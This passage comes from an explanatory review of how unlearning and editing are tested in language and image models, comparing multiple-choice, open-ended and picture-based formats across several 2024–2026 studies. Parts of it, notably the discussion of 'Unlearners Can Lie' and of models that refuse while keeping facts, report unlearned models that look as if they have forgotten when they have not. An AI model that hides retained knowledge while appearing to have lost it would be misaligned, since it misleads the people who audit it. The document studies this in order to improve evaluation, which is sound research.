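Unlearning worked best on formats that resembled the training material. Models trained to refuse questions changed most on simple questions, and those trained against plain text changed most on unfinished sentences. Ye and colleagues suggest that training suppressed the words of the answer but not the letter that stands for it in a multiple-choice list.

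Part of the difference arises because the two measures have different floors. A model that has lost a fact should give its exact words a probability near zero, but with four options it will still give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. Measured from that 25% floor, the multiple-choice fall is about 31% instead of 20% for gradient ascent, and about 9% instead of 6% for refusal training. Both are still much smaller than the falls on simple questions.

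The 58% fall after refusal training is also less impressive than it looks, because the probability of the right answer fell by 48% on simple questions about facts the model should have kept. The model had apparently become more likely to refuse questions in general.

Ye and colleagues propose ROCR, a method that redirects the model's internal representation of one person to another, such as Stephen King to Donald Trump. On Llama, it produced the largest fall in each of the four formats, including falls of 71% on simple questions and 25% on multiple choice. But by Sun and colleagues' definition, this would hide the facts rather than remove them, since the model confidently answers with facts about someone else.

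Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, trained models to forget claims from scientific papers. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, used one set for the training and tested the models on both. The table gives the error rates for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on computer science claims after gradient difference, a method that trains against some answers while reinforcing others.

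| Question type | Errors on the training set | Errors on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| True or false | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6% | 17.6% |

Unlearning raised the model's error rate from 5.8% to about 42% on the first set, but only from 10.8% to about 12% on the second. The model had therefore mostly unlearned the answers to particular questions rather than the claims behind them.

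Paul and colleagues think that true-or-false questions show more forgetting because multiple choice requires deeper understanding. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to answer "False". In their printed examples, the answer to the first true-or-false question about a claim is "True" and the answer to the second is "False". If the two sets follow that pattern, a model that avoids "True" would do badly on the first set and perfectly on the second. The opposite experiment fits this explanation too. After training on the second set, the model missed 49.5% of that set's true-or-false questions but only 1.0% of the first set's. The correct letter varies across multiple-choice questions, so a preference for or against one letter would not make the model miss them all.

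The fill-in-the-blank questions list two possible answers, so they are also forced-choice tests. The only open-ended test used 50 questions and measured the probability of the correct answers without grading what the model wrote. The average negative log-likelihood rose from 1.39 to 2.59. If this is an average per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability of a token fell from about 25% to 7.5%. There were no open-ended control questions, so the fall could partly reflect general damage to the model.

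In another small test, Paul and colleagues put the options of ten multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy fell from 94.6% before unlearning to 47.5% after, a much larger effect than in the table. With only ten questions, this result may depend more on which questions they chose than on option order.

These studies disagree on which format shows more forgetting, and most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in training data and scoring.

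| Study and method | Format that shows more forgetting | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, WHP+ | Open-ended | The false passages supplied other answers to write, but not always a better option to pick |
| Ye and colleagues, refusal training | Open-ended | The model had trained to refuse open-ended questions |
| Fan and colleagues, RMU | Multiple choice | The method changed the order of the letters but left some ability to write the answer |
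| Fan and colleagues, NPO on Llama | Both show a lot | The model could no longer write properly |
| Paul and colleagues, gradient difference | True or false, more than multiple choice | The model may have learned to avoid one word |

The model unlearned with RMU scored 27% on the multiple-choice test, which implies that it retained only about 3% of the answers after the usual correction for guessing. Yet its open-ended score was almost a quarter of the original model's. Recognizing an answer is usually easier than recalling it, so we would expect the multiple-choice test to show more retained knowledge than the open-ended test, not less.

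### "I don't know" as an option after unlearning

A model may choose "I don't know" even if it still has the fact. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) added "I don't know" as option E to the WMDP biology questions. Models unlearned with NPO and similar methods picked E very often, which made them appear not to know the answers.

The researchers then replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California", and the models still picked E about as often. When the researchers moved the option randomly among the five positions, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The model had appeared honest because it tended to choose the last option. This tendency would also lower its accuracy on the biology questions, whether or not it had forgotten the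 answers.

They also checked whether small changes to the prompt affected how often a model declined to answer. They describe six variants, though their appendix lists seven templates, perhaps because one is the baseline. The changes include extra line breaks, the word "ONLY" in capitals, lowercase letters, and names such as "alpha" and "beta" in place of letters. The standard deviation across variants was 1.1 for the original model, 12.1 after RMU, and 22.7 after RMU followed by refusal training. Not all of this variation is a fault, because one variant tells the model to pick E if it isn't sure, and a model that follows this instruction will change its answers for a good reason.

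Gu and colleagues found that two unlearned models declined to answer far less often when they were shown possible answers. One was made with their own method, ReVa, which takes a model that has undergone RMU and moves its internal activity on the forgotten topic towards the pattern it shows when it refuses. This model refused 60.9% of open-ended questions but chose "I don't know" on only 7.2% of multiple-choice ones. The other model, which underwent RMU followed by ordinary refusal training, had rates of 63.4% and 19.3%.

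Many of the open-ended refusals were also unstable. After each one, the researchers asked the model whether it was really sure that it didn't know. With ordinary refusal training, the model kept to its refusal on 26.2% of all questions, compared with 45.4% for ReVa. A reply of "yes" counted as keeping to the refusal, so a model that tends to say yes to everything, as the WHP+ model did, would seem perfectly consistent. The researchers could have tested for this by wording half of the follow-up questions so that "no" confirmed the refusal.

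## Comparisons on models that take images

To answer a question about a photograph, a model usually has to identify what it shows and then recall a fact about it. If an unlearned model no longer gives a person's birthplace when shown their face, it may have lost the birthplace, or only the link between the face and the name.

### Recognising the picture and recalling the fact

A tester can separate the two steps by asking the same question in three ways. Suppose a developer has edited a model to say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The tester can ask which city the tower is in while providing only a photo, only its name, or both. In the table, "yes" means the model gives the new answer, Rome.

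| Photo only | Name only | Photo and name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The model does not recognise the tower |
| No | No | No | The model cannot recall the new answer |
| No | Yes | No | The photo brings back the old answer |
| Yes | No | Yes | The new answer depends on the photo |

Multiple-choice options can make these patterns harder to see. A model that can't name the tower in a photo may still pick "Eiffel Tower" from a list of three landmarks, by luck or because the other two look nothing like the tower.

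In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) used the name-only and photo-only versions to test models on 1,090 cultural concepts. For example, they asked in which region people commonly play the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, at weddings. They then showed a picture of one and asked the same question about "this wind instrument". All the questions were open-ended, and a model graded the replies. The table shows the scores of three unedited models.

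| Model | Describes the concept from its name | Answers background questions from the name | Names the concept from a picture | Answers background questions from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.7% | 39.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 52.2% | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 67.7% | 44.6% | 40.2% |

GPT-5.2 could describe nine in ten concepts but name fewer than half from a picture. A tester who used only pictures would greatly underestimate what the model had learned.

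The scores also show that the two steps are not entirely separate. If GPT-5.2 had to name the concept before recalling a fact, and the two abilities were independent, it would answer about 30% of the background questions correctly from a picture (44.6% × 67.7%), but it scored 40.2%. The model may have learned more about the concepts it recognises, or the pictures may contain other clues, such as clothing that suggests a region. The judge also gave partial marks.

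Some image models can't be given an open-ended test. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, compares a picture with a list of captions and picks the closest match, so it can only choose among the options it is given. To test whether such a model has unlearned a face, a tester has to supply candidate names, and the result depends on the other names in the list. If the photo shows an old man and the distractors are the names of two young women, the model could pick the right name without having retained the face. Using hundreds of plausible names would make a correct guess less likely, but the test would still measure recognition rather than recall.

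### The formats of MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR

Two benchmarks from 2024 introduced mixed formats for testing unlearning in models that write about pictures. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, invented 500 people and gave them computer-generated faces. One is Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist in Oslo with a cat named Saffron. They trained models on these profiles, then had them unlearn 5%, 10% or 15% of the people. The benchmark also covers 153 real celebrities, and half of its questions come with a picture. It has three formats:

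- Multiple choice (11,530 questions) asks about details such as a person's birthplace or occupation.
- Free generation (4,612 questions) asks for a written answer. ROUGE-L measures its overlap with the reference answer, and GPT-4o rates its accuracy from 1 to 10.
- Fill-in-the-blank (4,612 questions) gives the person's name and a sentence with a gap. The reply must match the profile exactly.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of applying gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the old answers less likely, and found that which one seemed to work better depended on the test format. Unlearning from text alone lowered free-generation and fill-in scores more. Unlearning from pictures and text together lowered scores more on multiple-choice questions that included a picture.

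But the main results suggest that gradient ascent mostly damaged the model in general. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after unlearning 5% of the people.

| Format | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 51.7% → 44.4% | 46.1% → 39.1% |
| Accuracy of written answers (1 to 10) | 6.78 → 3.38 | 6.41 → 2.97 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 25.8% → 17.2% | 27.8% → 19.0% |

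In every format, the scores fell about as much for the people the model should have kept.

*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) adds faces to 200 fictitious authors from an existing text benchmark. It measures ROUGE-L on generated text, the right option's share of the options' total probability, and a "truth ratio", which compares a paraphrase of the correct caption with five altered versions. The last two are length-adjusted forms of text scoring. The benchmark has no fill-in questions.

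Dontsov and colleagues combine the three measures into one score using the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A model that writes nonsense but still gives the right option half the probability could get a combined score of zero, which looks like perfect forgetting. Four of their eleven methods scored zero on both the forgotten authors and the authors to be kept. A model trained without the forgotten authors scored 0.19 on them, so the right target was above zero.

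### Hiding the face but keeping the fact

In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on 500 real public figures, using facts the models already had. They asked every question twice, once about "the person in the image", with a photo, and once using the person's name. Each multiple-choice question has four options: the right answer, two plausible wrong answers, and either "I don't know" or "None of the above". They scored written answers by ROUGE-L recall.

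In one test, the goal was to remove all information about 30% of the people from Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows the results for gradient difference and MMUnlearner, a variant that changes only selected weights.

| Question | Before | Gradient difference | MMUnlearner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with photo | 60.4% | 14.0% | 14.1% |
| Multiple choice, with name | 60.0% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Written answer, with photo | 0.707 | 0.149 | 0.163 |
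| Written answer, with name | 0.748 | 0.760 | 0.756 |

Multiple-choice and open-ended questions both show a large loss when the question includes a photo and no loss when it includes the name. The model still answered questions about photos of other people as well as before, so it had lost the link to particular faces but kept the facts. A tester who used both formats but always included the photo would wrongly conclude that the facts were gone.

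The 14% scores are well below 25%, but the model may often have picked "I don't know" instead of avoiding the right answers.

Even the faces were not completely forgotten. When Guang and colleagues replaced the photos with new ones of the same people, more of the forgotten answers returned than with any of their changes to the wording.

### When the formats rank methods differently

In a second test, Guang and colleagues tried to make the model forget only some facts about each person. They used three language models to select facts that the person might want removed, such as details of Jimi Hendrix's childhood. The table shows the results for questions with a photo. KL minimisation penalises changes to the model's output on facts it should keep, while MANU disables or prunes selected neurons.

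| Method | Forget: multiple choice | Forget: written | Keep: multiple choice | Keep: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.5% | 0.625 | 61.2% | 0.742 |
| Gradient difference | 58.9% | 0.682 | 64.8% | 0.769 |
| KL minimisation | 56.0% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 0.732 |
| MANU | 56.3% | 0.556 | 56.4% | 0.604 |
| NPO | 40.8% | 0.312 | 47.7% | 0.409 |
| MMUnlearner | 67.9% | 0.197 | 67.4% | 0.630 |

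MMUnlearner scores best for forgetting on written answers and worst on multiple choice, where the model picked the old answers more often than before. The name-only questions show the same pattern (66.9% and 0.254). The model apparently still had most of the facts but had stopped writing them. Guang and colleagues report that the model sometimes gave suitable refusals, which would explain both results.

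ROUGE-L probably exaggerates the difference, because the reference answers are full sentences that partly restate the question, and a refusal loses credit for omitting those words as well as the answer itself.

The reversal did not occur on the other model, Gemma3-12B. MMUnlearner left that model slightly more likely to pick the old answers (70.3%, up from 66.3%) and hardly changed its written score (0.580, up from 0.574).

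A third test required the model to forget all sensitive facts about each person. On Qwen, it produced a different reversal in the ranking of methods between written answers and multiple choice. Gradient ascent had the best (lowest) score on written answers, at 0.208 against 0.448 for gradient difference. Gradient difference was best on multiple choice, at 34.8% against 51.7% for gradient ascent. But gradient ascent also cut the written score on facts to be kept from 0.750 to 0.312, so its apparent success probably reflects damage to the model's writing.

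### Memory of particular questions

Before testing unlearning, a researcher should check that the model learned the facts. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and two related models, one that uses the Mistral language model (BakLLaVA) and one that uses a Qwen language model. They took 1,000 picture questions from each of two multiple-choice collections, MMBench and ScienceQA, and marked 100 from each to be forgotten. They trained an original model on all 1,000 questions and a reference model on the 900 not marked.

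The difference between the two models on the 100 questions measures how much the original model gained by training on them. Khan and colleagues then rotated the options by one or two places, which changed the correct letter but left the picture, the question and the text of the answers the same.

| Model and questions | Original model | Reference model | Gap | Gap after moving the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
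| LLaVA, MMBench | 99% | 81% | 18 points | 5 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 95% | 77% | 18 points | 7 |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 11 |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 98% | 77% | 21 points | 8 |
| Qwen version, MMBench | 100% | 82% | 18 points | 15 |
| Qwen version, ScienceQA | 99% | 85% | 14 points | 9 |

For LLaVA and BakLLaVA, between 45% and 72% of the gap disappeared. LLaVA's accuracy on the MMBench questions fell from 99% to 88%, while the reference model's stayed about the same. Much of the original models' gain evidently came from memorizing particular questions in a particular order, perhaps just which letter went with which question. An unlearning method could erase that memory and score well without removing any knowledge of the subject. The Qwen version kept more of its gap, especially on MMBench.

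With only 100 questions, the standard error of each gap is about 4 or 5 points, so LLaVA's remaining gaps of 5 and 7 points could be largely due to chance.

Khan and colleagues then retrained LLaVA on each question with its options in four different orders. The gap was now 15 or 16 points on the training questions. It was 14 points when they reversed the options, an order the model had not trained on, so the model had learned something about the answers themselves.

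They unlearned the questions in their original order only, and on ScienceQA some of the lost answers came back in other orders. Of the questions they got wrong in the original order, the unlearned models answered 25% correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for the reference model. That 6% is only one question, because the reference model got just 18 of the 100 wrong. If its true rate were 25%, it would still recover one or none of the 18 about 4% of the time. On MMBench, the rates were similar (9% for the unlearned models and 7% for the reference model).

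### Overshooting the reference model

The reference models answered 77% to 85% of the 100 questions without training on them, which sets the target for unlearning. Khan and colleagues tested six unlearning methods at three learning rates, which control how strongly training changes the model. They produced 234 unlearned models in the main study and measured each one's distance from the reference:

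D = |difference in accuracy on forgotten questions| + |difference in accuracy on kept questions|.

For example, the reference for LLaVA on MMBench scored 81% on the forgotten questions and 96% on the kept ones. An unlearned model that scored 31% and 46% would have a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

Many models overshot the reference in this way at high learning rates. For LLaVA, training on randomly chosen wrong answers gave the lowest accuracy on forgotten questions at every learning rate, but at the highest rate it also produced the model farthest from the reference (D = 1.49 on MMBench). Of the 234 models, 64 fell below 70% accuracy on the questions they should still have been able to answer.

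Compared with the original model, 132 of the other 170 models were closer to the reference in accuracy, but 159 of the 170 were farther from it in their internal activity on the forgotten questions. Similar accuracy therefore did not mean that the models had become similar internally, though the greater distance may partly reflect how much training changed each model, since any large change tends to increase it.

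Errors in the testing software can hide all of this. Khan and colleagues tried removing the options from the prompt and accepting any reply that contained the correct letter. An untrained model then scored 87% for the correct letter and 84% for a wrong one, presumably because ordinary sentences contain most of these letters. With this scorer, the 18-point gaps for LLaVA shrank to 4 points on MMBench and −1 on ScienceQA. MMBench also repeats many questions with the options in different orders, so if the questions were split at random, about half of those to be forgotten would have another copy among those to be kept.

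The main study excludes MLLMU-Bench because the model had barely learned the benchmark's facts. It answered 18.9% of the questions to be forgotten, compared with 6.2% for the reference model. In a separate check, models were trained longer on the profiles and asked to identify people. The trained model named the right person 62.2% of the time, and the reference model never did. Their word-overlap scores were closer, at 45.2% and 27.6%, because the reference model still got credit for using the standard wording of a biography.

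### Whether edits carry over to new pictures and to text

Nikandrou and colleagues also tried to correct models that couldn't name cultural concepts. Each edit taught the model the right name for one picture, such as "nadaswaram". They then asked for the name in a different picture of the same concept, along with text-only questions about what the concept looks like and background questions about the edited picture, such as where people play the instrument. The table shows the results for single edits to Qwen3-VL 8B.

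| Method | Edited picture | New picture | Appearance, text only | Background, with edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the link between the vision and language parts | 98.7% | 22.6% | 21.3% | 20.6% |
| Fine-tune the last language layer | 100.0% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 15.6% |
| MEND | 93.1% | 85.9% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| GRACE | 100.0% | 6.4% | 21.3% | 17.0% |
| WISE (text version) | 100.0% | 96.1% | 17.3% | 14.2% |
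| IKE (puts examples in the prompt) | 96.8% | 96.4% | 20.7% | 23.2% |

The editing methods' success rates on new pictures ranged from 6% to 96%. GRACE applies a stored correction only when the model's internal activity closely matches the original case, which rarely happens with a picture of a different nadaswaram in a different setting. With IKE, the model did well on new pictures but kept its earlier answers to only about 30% of unrelated questions.

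None of the methods improved the text-only answers. Fine-tuning the link between the vision and language parts can't change those answers, because the link isn't active without a picture, so 21.3% must be the unedited model's score. GRACE matched that score and the others fell below it. The test is demanding, though, because an edit that attaches a name to a picture doesn't describe the object's appearance in words.

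After these edits, the model scored 14% to 23% on the background questions. It could nearly always name the edited picture after most of the edits, so a failure to recognise the picture doesn't obviously explain the low scores. The unedited model had answered 39.3% of background questions from the name alone, but that figure covers all the concepts, and the model probably had fewer facts about the ones it couldn't recognise. Asking the edited model the same questions with the name in place of the picture would show how many facts it had but failed to connect with the picture.

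Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that the model may identify what the picture shows too late in its layers to look up the related facts. Most of these methods edit the second half of the language model, so they could correct the name without helping the model look up those facts.

In *ReasonEdit*, Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested their editor with multiple-choice questions about pictures, taking the most probable option as the model's answer. The editor leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the correct answer and a person's explanation of it, then adds both to the prompt when a similar picture and question appear. The model can therefore pass by matching a sentence in the prompt to an option.

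The edits carried over well to similar new pictures, with 91% to 98% correct across four models and two datasets, FVQA and A-OKVQA. On FVQA, however, the unedited models already got 47% to 52% of these new pictures right, despite getting every original picture wrong. Many of the original errors must have depended on the particular picture, so the edits added only about 40 to 45 points. On A-OKVQA, the unedited models got 10% to 15% right, so nearly all of the success came from the edits.

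Qiu and colleagues used six measures, none of which uses a text-only question. The method finds stored corrections by comparing pictures and questions together, so good results on similar pictures don't show that it would find a correction from a name alone.

### The layout of the options

Changing the order of the answers doesn't remove every effect of the multiple-choice format. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven image models on five datasets, including MMBench and A-OKVQA, with 48 layouts of the same options. The layouts differed in their labels (capital letters, lower-case letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and in the punctuation after the labels and between the options. The researchers rotated the options throughout to balance position bias.

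On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first among the models when the layout of the answer options changed from "(a)" with line breaks to "A." with commas. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two layouts. Larger models did not always vary less in accuracy across layouts. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL varied less than the 7-billion one on another dataset, V\*Bench, but the larger Gemma 3 model varied more than the smaller one.

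Part of the cause is how a model divides text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A is never a separate token in the prompt, even though the model has to reply with it. Several models were less accurate with layouts that were split this way. Gemma 3 always kept the letter separate and had the smallest variation in the main comparison.

These models were unedited, but the same problem could affect a test of retention. If a tester uses different layouts before and after an edit, the score could change even if the edit did nothing. An edit could also change how well a model reads the same layout, just as it could change the model's letter preferences, so a tester should use a few layouts both before and after the edit.

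Rosenthal and colleagues also compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions about pictures. Multiple choice substantially overestimated the models' abilities, and the rankings from the two formats correlated only weakly.
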